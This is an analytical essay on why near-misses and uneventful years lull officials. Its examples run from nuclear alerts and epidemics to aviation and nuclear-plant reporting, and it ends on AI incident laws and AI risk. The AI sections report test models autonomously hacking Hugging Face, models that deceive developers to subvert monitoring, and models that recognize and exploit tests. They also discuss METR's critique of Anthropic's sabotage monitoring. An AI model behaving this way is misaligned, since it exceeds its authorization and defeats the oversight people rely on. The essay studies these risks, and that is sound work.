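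In a 1998 paper, the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how professional observers of world politics react to "close-call counterfactuals", claims that a small change would have sent history in another direction. He measured how strongly they believed in general theories, such as the theory that nuclear deterrence is robust. He also measured their need for closure and simplicity, which is roughly a preference for firm, simple answers over open questions. Then he asked how plausible they found various alternative histories, including some in which the Cold War became an actual war.

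Experts tended to reject claims of a close call that undermined a theory they favored, which Tetlock called the "I was not almost wrong" defense. Those who believed in deterrence, for example, were less willing to accept that it had nearly failed. The tendency was strongest among people with a high need for closure.

His second study examined failed forecasts. Here the experts, again especially those with a high need for closure, welcomed close calls, because an event that nearly happened made their forecast look almost right. For instance, an expert who had wrongly predicted the breakup of Canada could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

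The first result alone would not prove bias, because someone with good reasons to think deterrence is robust should also doubt stories in which it almost collapsed. It is harder to defend being stricter about close calls that threaten one's theory than about those that rescue one's forecast. Sometimes a close call is real and the forecaster is entitled to mention it, but forecasters should be equally willing to accept real close calls that count against their theories.

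In the Georgetown experiments, reading about a lucky escape made people feel safer. Tetlock's work suggests that a near-miss may also fail to alarm officials because they were confident beforehand. Many of his experts already felt sure of their theory and concluded that the escape had never been narrow. Muskie's confidence in human judgment in 1980 might have come from the June incidents or from a long-held belief, and the record of his meeting doesn't show which.

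The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow later worked with Tetlock on a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Experts who imagined in detail how the crisis could have ended in violence came to think such endings more likely. But the probabilities they gave to different outcomes could then add up to more than 100%, so the exercise may have led them from underestimating the danger to overestimating it.

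### Israel's alert in the spring of 1973

Brown had also told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause anyone to ignore a real one. Historians often accuse Israel's leaders of making that mistake in 1973.

In April and May 1973, Israel received intelligence that Egypt would soon attack. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was more worried, and the army went on an expensive alert known as Blue-White. No attack came. In the autumn Egypt and Syria massed troops on their borders with Israel, and Zeira again judged war improbable. Elazar put the standing army on high alert on 5 October, but the government did not start a large call-up of reserves until the next morning. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

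The spring could plausibly have contributed. Zeira had been right when his more anxious colleagues were wrong, which gave his opinion extra weight, and another needless alert would have been expensive and embarrassing. But one success was weak evidence that he could read Egypt's intentions. Suppose Elazar had thought there was a 50% chance that Zeira could. The chance of war after a reassuring judgment might be 5% if Zeira had this ability and 30% if he didn't. A spring without war should then have raised Elazar's confidence in him only from 50% to 58%.

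The spring warning may not have been wrong. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later said he had planned to attack in May but postponed it. Some historians believe him, while others think he was not ready or was trying to mislead Israel. If he did postpone a real attack, Zeira was right partly by luck. Michael Handel, a scholar of intelligence, pointed out that an alert can persuade an enemy to wait, which makes the warning that prompted it look like a false alarm.

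Other scholars give the spring less importance. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, puts more weight on Zeira himself and on "the Conception", the Israeli name for the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. He also argues that Zeira had not switched on special listening devices in Egypt, but let his superiors believe that they were working and had picked up nothing. Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski traced the errors of Zeira and his chief Egypt analyst to a high need for closure, the trait that Tetlock measured in his experts.

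The Conception was older than the Blue-White alert, so Zeira would probably have misjudged October even without the alert. The false alarm better explains why others deferred to him, though its effect on them was not immediate. On 21 May Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, told the general staff to prepare for a war later that summer. By July he was telling *Time* magazine that he expected no major war for ten years. It seems to have taken a few more quiet weeks after the alert, and perhaps Israel's confidence in its own strength, to change his mind.

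### SARS and the early response to COVID-19

Epidemics allow a broader comparison, because many governments face the same disease after different experiences. In 2003 severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease, spread from China and killed 774 people, but most of the world had no cases. After a related virus appeared in Wuhan, *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) compared places with and without experience of SARS.

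From 20 to 31 January 2020, when few countries had any COVID-19 cases, Google searches for SARS were twice as high in the 28 places outside mainland China that had had SARS cases in 2003 as in 150 others. In the ten places where SARS had killed someone, they were five times as high as elsewhere. People in places that had had SARS cases also searched more for information about the new virus.

Ru and colleagues then examined when governments in 142 countries adopted the strictest forms of six measures. Rising case numbers led to action everywhere, but the connection was stronger in countries that had had SARS deaths, by 65% for canceling public events, 115% for closing schools and 195% for closing workplaces. The published version (Ru, Yang and Zou 2021, in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*) adds that people with SARS experience complied better with social distancing.

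Countries near China might have reacted faster for other reasons, so Ru and colleagues controlled for trade with China and compared countries within the same continent. They also found the pattern outside Asia, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because only three places there recorded SARS deaths in 2003. Canada had more than 40, and France and South Africa had one each. One death probably had little influence on the French government 17 years later. The wider group of places with any SARS cases includes Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States, which many people remember as slow to act in 2020.

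The study is probably partly right about places such as Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong, where SARS killed dozens or hundreds of people. But memory may not be the whole reason. After 2003 these governments set up new agencies, hospital wards and emergency plans, which officials could use even if they had forgotten SARS or were too young to remember it. The epidemic also "opened a window" for reform of emergency management in mainland China, according to SMU City Perspectives.

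China had lost more people to SARS than any other country, but that experience did not ensure a prompt response to COVID-19. When a Wuhan doctor, Li Wenliang, warned colleagues about a SARS-like virus on 30 December 2019, the police reprimanded him. A leading epidemiologist confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people three weeks after Li's warning. Local officials had strong reasons to avoid bad news, even if they remembered SARS.

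SARS is evidence that a severe epidemic can keep concern high for years, but it does not show that a mild one lowers concern below what it would have been with no epidemic.

### The pandemic that was milder than expected

In 2009, a new influenza virus spread around the world within weeks, and governments that had been preparing for a pandemic like the one in 1918 ordered huge quantities of vaccine. The virus was far less deadly than they had feared. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, though researchers later estimated the true toll at around 284,000.

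The 2009 H1N1 flu was a real pandemic that was mild largely by luck, but many politicians treated the response to it as an overreaction. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticized governments and the World Health Organization for wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. An official British review, however, found the government's response proportionate and effective.

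France had about a billion surgical masks in 2009 but only 117 million usable ones when COVID-19 arrived. It is difficult to blame the mild 2009 pandemic alone for the drop, since much of it came around 2018, when tests found that most of the old stock was no longer fit for use and officials replaced only a fraction. By then they had been through nearly a decade without another pandemic and several rounds of budget cuts.

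The United States distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from its national stockpile in 2009 and never replaced most of them. Money was short there too after the financial crisis. If the 2009 pandemic had been as deadly as the one in 1918, Congress would surely have paid to replace the respirators, but it might also have neglected the stockpile if there had been no pandemic.

The official COVID-19 inquiry found in 2024 that the British government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its only strategy, kept since 2011, concentrated on influenza. In this case, recent experience may have focused officials' concern on the last disease more than it reduced that concern.

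### Officials who answer to voters

A simpler explanation for much of this neglect is that officials may be as worried as ever but have little to gain from prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward prevention. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They compared each county with itself over time, to separate the effect of spending from lasting differences between counties, and controlled for national conditions in each election.

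Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness. Doubling relief spending added about half a percentage point to the party's share of the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief in the years before the 1988 election to 5 cents in the years before the 2004 election.

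Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within one election cycle, or about $15 once later years are counted. In their data, spending 1% more over two election cycles reduced later damage by about 0.105%. The extra spending cost $6.7 million and saved about $49.4 million, since damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle. Based on their standard error, the saving within a cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. They also note that the estimate is an average, and that the next project would probably do less good than the best ones already funded.

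If they are right, a president could believe every forecast and still underspend on preparedness. But voters may be responding to years without disasters. Healy and Malhotra suggest that people undervalue preparedness partly because they cannot see the damage it prevents. So a lack of visible disasters could mislead voters directly and influence officials only through them.

### Telling the two explanations apart

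The two explanations predict different behavior in some situations, as the table shows.

| Situation | If quiet years lower officials' own concern | If officials are following voters |
|---|---|---|
| A close call that stays secret | Precautions may weaken | No change |
| Officials who never face an election | They lose concern too | They stay worried, though politicians may cut their budgets |
| A president who cannot run again | Spends no more on prevention than in the first term | Spends more, unless the party objects |
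| An official's own house on a flood plain | Drops the insurance after dry years | Keeps the insurance while cutting the public budget |

Officials' private precautions and classified decisions reveal more than the probabilities they state, which is why the nuclear records are useful. Voters knew little about how close the Goldsboro bomb had come to exploding, so they had no part in the decision to keep the bombers in the air. In 1980 Brown called the warning system's faults "very serious" in a memo that voters would not see for decades. Zeira was a soldier and did not have to win an election, so pressure from voters cannot explain his mistake either.

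Spending on natural disasters provides some evidence for the opposite conclusion. Healy and Malhotra found that when a county suffered more damage than usual, relief spending there rose clearly, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly in the same three-year period. If disasters had made officials themselves much more concerned, they should have wanted more of both. Federal emergency managers told Healy and Malhotra that relief had grown partly because critics of the government's handling of the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew focused on its failures to help victims afterwards. However, Healy and Malhotra also note that preparedness is higher in places with past disasters, so experience may matter over a longer period than one election cycle.

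## When near-misses are recorded and treated as warnings

Some organizations treat near-misses as warnings rather than reassurance. US airlines have so few accidents that they have to learn from near-misses to keep improving. The evidence suggests they do this for some kinds of near-miss but not others.

### Which near-misses airlines learned from

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines became safer after accidents and near-misses. Their regressions compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between careful and careless airlines could not explain the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

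Madsen says in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* that airlines learn from a near-miss only if it belongs to a category the industry recognizes and people know that such events have caused accidents before. Steep, fast "slam dunk" landings at Burbank, California, apparently did not meet these conditions. Pilots had made them without an accident, although the runway is fairly short for a Boeing 737. On 5 March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 landed this way, went through a metal blast fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station.

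The airline results fit the experiments in which a flattened car alarmed people but a harmless hurricane did not. But a frightening near-miss also attracts investigators, who may force an airline to change regardless of what its managers think. Airlines would also have little to learn from incidents that look harmless if most of them really were harmless, though the Burbank crash shows that some are dangerous.

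Even detailed records can be hard to interpret. According to Georgetown University, a month of surveillance at four airports found no taxiway collisions, but 40 cases in which two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Interactions between aircraft | Within three seconds of collision | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (Kennedy) | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
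| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |

Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta's 21 close encounters mean that a collision is more likely there, or that people at Atlanta are good at keeping aircraft close together safely. Georgetown University states that such encounters were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but by these counts Atlanta's rate was about 11% lower. Memphis stands out more, with five close encounters when the average rate would have produced one or two. Interpreting any of these encounters requires knowing whether a pilot saw the other aircraft and braked, or happened to arrive three seconds late.

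### What leaders say and reward

Leaders can influence whether their staff recognize near-misses. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* analyzes a database of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions, which covers 1989 to 2010 according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). NASA staff reported more near-misses when the agency's leaders emphasized safety over other goals such as efficiency, and when a project had more at stake.

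Columbia's last launch came when few people at NASA were reporting near-misses. Someone who saw only the number of reports could have concluded that the spacecraft were becoming more reliable. The same ambiguity affects the study, since a rise in reports could mean more faults rather than more attention to them. Laboratory experiments help resolve this ambiguity because the researchers control what happens in the story. In these experiments, too, people were better at telling near-misses from successes when the organization emphasized safety or the stakes were high.

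*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) tested other messages in three experiments. Reminders of accountability, the project's importance or the need to avoid risk made people more critical of near-misses. The participants were MBA students and NASA managers and contractors, similar to the people who rated the lucky project manager, Chris, about as highly as a successful one.

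The reminders were subtle, and psychologists have struggled to replicate many other effects of subtle prompts. A message may also work once in an experiment but have no effect when employees hear it at every meeting. Madsen told BYU News that leaders have to back up what they say about safety, because employees are good at noticing what managers really value. A minister who praises openness and then promotes the agency head with the fewest reported problems will probably get fewer reports.

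### Near-misses in a radiation clinic

Hospital staff can judge lucky escapes much more severely than the people who rated Chris did. In *Psychological safety and near miss events in radiation oncology*, Kundu, Jung and colleagues asked 95 members of a hospital department about six versions of one patient's treatment. Patients with a pacemaker need clearance from a heart specialist before radiation, so someone has to check whether each patient has a pacemaker. Staff rated each version from 1 (failure) to 7 (success) and estimated, also on a seven-point scale, how likely their colleagues were to report it.

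| What happened | Rating as a success | Likelihood of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Staff checked, and there was no pacemaker | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| The routine check prevented harm | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| By chance, the patient had no pacemaker | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Someone happened to check in time | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| The patient had a pacemaker but came to no harm | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| The patient had a pacemaker and developed an irregular heartbeat | 1.2 | 6.5 |

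Staff distinguished sharply between a safeguard that worked and an escape by luck. One reason may be that they saw all six versions, which made it obvious how little separated the harmless ones from the last, whereas each person who rated Chris saw only one ending. The staff also had a definite rule for judging the events. An agency reviewing a close call could create a similar comparison by describing what would have happened without the luck.

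Luck still affected what staff expected their colleagues to report. They thought colleagues were much less likely to report a missed check when the patient turned out not to have a pacemaker, even though the mistake was the same.

Psychological safety is the belief that one can speak up without being punished or embarrassed. In a fuller analysis of 78 completed surveys, staff who felt more psychologically safe were also more willing to report actual harm and near-misses that came close to causing it. Psychological safety had no clear relationship with willingness to report near-misses in which harm merely could have happened. A supportive workplace may therefore do least to encourage reports of the near-misses that people find easiest to dismiss.

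Jung, Kundu and Raldow (2023), in *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems*, linked survey answers from the same department to reports filed in 2018. Senior physicians felt the most psychologically safe and filed the fewest reports per person. Radiation therapists felt the least safe but filed 1.35 each, and physicists and dosimetrists, who plan the doses, filed 1.78. In interviews, physicians said they could raise a problem directly with a colleague, while others used the computer system because they were afraid to speak in person or felt that nobody listened.

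The difference may arise partly because therapists and physicists see more mistakes. The comparison also leaves out 74 of the 203 reports filed that year, which were anonymous. Still, it suggests that an organization can learn from people before they are all comfortable, if it gives them a formal way to report.

### Making it safe for pilots to report

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. As *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* recounts, a United Airlines flight had nearly crashed for the same reason weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry.

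The FAA set up a national reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. The FAA therefore agreed to pay for a system run by NASA, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA an account of something that seemed unsafe, even if nothing came of it. Under FAA rules, NASA may not pass on information that might identify anyone involved, and the FAA may not ask for it.

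Pilots also get limited immunity. If a pilot files a report within ten days, the FAA waives the fine or suspension, though it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. According to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. Pilots therefore have a strong reason to report a misheard instruction but much less reason to report a shortcut they knowingly take every week, even though habits like that are how deviance becomes normal.

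The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. More recently it has received over 10,000 a month. Reports have increased about 25-fold since the 1970s because there are more flights and because more people know about the system and find it easy to use, not because flying has become that much more dangerous. Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard that nobody had noticed, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is.

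Near-miss reports are useful only if someone acts on them. InvestigateWest's *Free training* reports that FAA officials told congressional investigators they would not otherwise know about 95% of the incidents revealed by NASA's system and a related one run by airlines. It adds that some experts thought the FAA paid too little attention to the results. Before the collision near Reagan National, people reviewed pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters and saw no heightened risk.

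### Putting a number on a close call

Nuclear power had a near-miss similar to the United flight's. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators made a similar mistake, and about half the core melted.

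That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, began its Accident Sequence Precursor program. Reactor owners have to report certain events, such as a fault that could have disabled a safety system, even if no one was harmed. NRC analysts then estimate each serious event's conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that it would have ended in damage to the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong.

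On 10 August 2020 a violent windstorm cut all outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, but nuclear fuel produces heat long after a shutdown and needs constant cooling. Two diesel generators powered the cooling equipment for about a day. Debris clogged a strainer in a cooling-water system and operators had to bypass it, but the core was not damaged.

To analyze an event like this, the NRC starts with a model of the plant that includes the ways its equipment can fail. Analysts give the loss of power a probability of 1, because it happened, and do the same for each equipment failure that occurred. Equipment that worked keeps its usual probability of failing. They then add up the probabilities of every sequence of events that ends in core damage.

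A simplified version with invented numbers gives an idea of the sums. Suppose both generators would fail during a day-long power cut one time in 200, and the remaining pumps and portable equipment would then fail to save the core one time in six:

1 × 1/200 × 1/6 ≈ 0.0008

The NRC's actual estimate for Duane Arnold was also about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. The agency counts any event above 1 in a million as a precursor and any at or above 1 in 1,000 as a significant precursor, so this storm fell just short of significant. The yearly risk from such storms is this probability multiplied by how often they strike. If they struck once a century, the risk would be 8 in a million per year.

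Under this method, an official cannot cite the generators' success as a reason to dismiss the event. Their success does provide some information, as the calculations for the minister's flood walls showed, but it is only one trial. Analysts can estimate a generator's reliability much better from thousands of tests and starts at many plants, and use that estimate in the model.

The method depends on the model including the right failures, so the program is better at measuring dangers that engineers already understand than at warning of new ones. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had allowed the owner to postpone the inspection by several weeks. Its analysts put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, but the calculation took more than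 two years because they first had to work out how such a hole would behave.

### Missing reports and useless ones

Most reporting systems miss many near-misses. OncLive's *Room for Improvement Reporting Near Misses and Errors in Radiation Oncology* describes a survey of four academic clinics with sophisticated reporting systems. Ninety-seven percent of staff agreed they were responsible for reporting errors and near-misses, yet up to a third had been involved in or known about a minor event and not reported it. *Nurses' Silence Behavior as a Mediator Between Authentic Leadership and Near-Miss Reporting* lists fear, blame, unclear procedures and a lack of feedback among the reasons nurses stay silent.

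A low count of reported near-misses is therefore hard to interpret. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a review of hospital research, points out that a low count may reflect good teamwork or fear of disclosure. If ministers set targets for reducing near-misses, the easiest way for their staff to meet the targets is to report fewer.

Encouraging people to report everything creates the opposite problem, which is that many of the reports are useless. In *Learning from Workers' Near-miss Reports to Improve Organizational Management*, researchers reviewed 249 near-misses that workers recorded in one quarter. Only 167 were valid near-misses that happened at work. However, the researchers rated 26% of those as critical risks and another 30% as high risks. An organization that stopped reading the reports because a third were useless would have missed more than 90 serious ones.

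People can also learn to ignore warnings when there are too many. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated that 85% to 99% of the alarms from medical devices required no action. Staff respond by turning alarms down or off, as someone did in the operating room that Banja describes. The commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal.

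The NRC's thresholds are one solution because they let analysts spend months on a few serious events and set the rest aside. NASA's staff also screen incoming reports for urgent hazards. Both approaches need experts and steady funding, which a government may be tempted to cut after several quiet years.

### What AI developers have to report

AI incident laws are new, and they mostly require developers to report events that have already caused harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also count. If an AI system nearly shut down a power grid and an engineer happened to notice in time, the developer would generally not have to report it.

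Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice that many of them signed also covers serious security breaches, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), even if nobody has yet used them to do harm. A separate duty to report incidents with "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, was due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the underlying rules for those systems, in some cases until 2028.

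California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law lists four kinds of incident, three of which require harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury".

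The fourth kind is a true near-miss. A developer has to report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" if this demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk", even when nobody is hurt. However, deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, and the developer largely decides whether the risk has materially increased.

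New York legislators first passed a broader definition in the RAISE Act in June 2025. It covered stolen weights, unauthorized use and the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This resembles the nuclear approach, in which a failed safeguard matters even if another one holds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027 and keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

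There are reasonable arguments for a narrow definition. Hundreds of millions of people use these AI models, and a rule that covered every unrequested action could overwhelm a small state office with reports. Regulators also cannot yet triage AI incidents as the NRC does, because nobody has a tested model of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, so nobody can tell how close a given failure came to causing one. But such a model would have to be built partly from records of near-misses, which these laws mostly do not collect.

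The laws also give developers few of the incentives that persuade pilots to report. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and protects some employees who disclose serious dangers, but developers get no general immunity for reporting promptly. Reporting a close call may give regulators grounds to investigate the company. If a company decides that the risk did not "materially" increase, it can keep the event to itself, and officials may never learn of the close call if nothing goes wrong afterwards.

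## Officials' concern about AI during years without a disaster

AI has a much shorter record than dams or airliners. Large numbers of people began using chatbots in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has not caused a catastrophe in the four years since. Forecasters warn of catastrophes far larger than anything that has happened so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined three of them in a risk report in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the three are misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons.

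Smaller harms from AI are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. It also finds growing evidence that hackers, including groups linked to governments, use AI in real cyberattacks.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing, one of them unreleased, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part but found it "mind-blowing" that the models had done everything autonomously.

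In the terms used earlier, the break-in was an accident with small losses. It might also have been a near-miss for something worse, depending on what the models could have done next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". If he is right, the main protection against a disaster on that scale in July was that the models could not yet cause one, and that protection will weaken as models improve.

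### Failed predictions of doom

In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces. Sacks argued that the pessimists had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, their makers kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes that he added that "this could change". He did not argue that AI was safe because nothing terrible had happened.

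This is a better argument than pointing to a few quiet years, because it tests a specific prediction. Anyone who forecast that one company would be far ahead by 2025 was wrong and deserves less trust. But many people who worry about a rapid take-off expect it only once AI can do most AI research. AI could not do that in 2025, so they too would have expected a close race. By September 2026 Amodei was citing "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" as a reason to slow down.

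A close race also doesn't rule out a catastrophe. A terrorist could get help with a biological weapon from any sufficiently capable model, whether or not its maker led the field. Competition may even tempt companies to take risks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

Whether the lack of a catastrophe counts against a forecaster also depends on the forecast. The table shows three forecasts and the chance of four years without a catastrophe under each, assuming the risk stays constant over time.

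| Forecast of a catastrophe | Hazard rate | Chance of four clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% within 50 years | 0.1% a year | 99.6% |
| 50% within 20 years | 3.4% a year | 87% |
| 50% within four years | 16% a year | 50% |

When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Someone with that view, or even one ten times as pessimistic, has little reason to change it after four quiet years. But suppose someone in late 2022 thought a forecast of a 50% chance of catastrophe within four years was as likely to be right as a forecast of no danger. That person should now give the first forecast a probability of 33%. Officials can therefore reasonably discount the forecasters who named early dates, but not the others.

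Sacks's later statements suggest that quiet years were not the main reason for his position. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could cost the United States its lead in AI (Fortune, *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism*, 2026). In August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, he was still objecting to safety regulation. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) reports that he compared Amodei's proposals to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which Americans associate with long queues. If Sacks had been relying on an uneventful record, a serious incident should have made him at least somewhat more cautious.

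### A record made by older systems

Others think the early years are weak evidence about the present because AI has changed so much. By the method used earlier for the minister's river, four years without a disaster cannot rule out a 53% annual chance of one. That figure assumes the chance has been constant. If it has been rising, most of the record provides almost no evidence about the current risk.

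AI's ability to do damage has probably risen. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By the end of 2026, the strongest agents often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Most of the period without a disaster therefore involved systems that could not have carried out a long, complicated attack even if asked.

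Regulators have relied on a different system's safety record before. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots. Two crashes followed, and regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year. An official who cites the safe use of chatbots in 2023 as evidence about the autonomous agents of 2026 makes a similar argument.

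Kroll and colleagues, however, would reject parts of the forecasters' case. They think the focus on hypothetical future inventions distracts from how real systems fail, and they deny that AI is too new for ordinary safety methods. In their view, organizations create the conditions for disasters by rushing, hiding bad news and rewarding the wrong things, and all of this is already common in the technology industry. If they are right, officials can look for conditions that came before disasters in other industries instead of waiting for AI to build up a record of its own. The weakness of this approach is hindsight, since many organizations that rush and hide bad news never have a disaster.

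They also would not describe the past few years as free of harm. One of their examples is a widely cited 2019 study of a program that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. The program estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Black patients had less money spent on them for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. An official who looks only for a catastrophe could miss harm of this kind, which happens gradually to many people.

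### Acting before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues say officials face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Officials who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They make no policy recommendations in their report, so they don't try to settle which mistake is worse.

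Some AI companies have already taken precautions without proof of harm. In 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. By contrast, NASA expected engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe on the night before Challenger's launch.

Another approach is to decide in advance what will trigger action. Under an "if-then" commitment, a developer or government agrees to take a certain precaution if a test finds a certain dangerous ability. Years without a disaster should weaken this approach less, because the precaution doesn't depend on anyone feeling worried. But it does depend on reliable tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models increasingly recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go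 unnoticed. This weakens one of the best alternatives officials have to judging the risk by the lack of past disasters, which tells them little.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic became more worried about its own models during a period without a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it thought the evidence might still support the earlier rating.

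METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of this assessment on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend). But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

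If METR is right, years without a catastrophe show very little about how models would behave if they could do more. Suppose an official thinks the chance that a company's models will attempt something catastrophic in a given year is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If current models would succeed in only one attempt in 100, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.9%. Five years without a catastrophe should then lower her confidence in the 90% figure only from 50% to 49%.

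If later models succeeded half the time, the yearly risk would be 5% on the first view and 45% on the second, and the official would still have almost no idea which view was correct. She could be wrong to expect the danger to stay small, even if she is right that it is small now.

Failed attempts would distinguish the two views much sooner, if somebody noticed them. A model that tries and fails nine years out of ten leaves evidence long before an attempt succeeds. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The Army's empty file of near-misses around Reagan National Airport had a similar weakness.

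The result of METR's review is only partly alarming, because developers may improve their safeguards as fast as they improve their models, and better models might be easier to align. But officials can't infer either from the clean record, so they would need separate evidence.

### Claude Mythos and the PHP flaws

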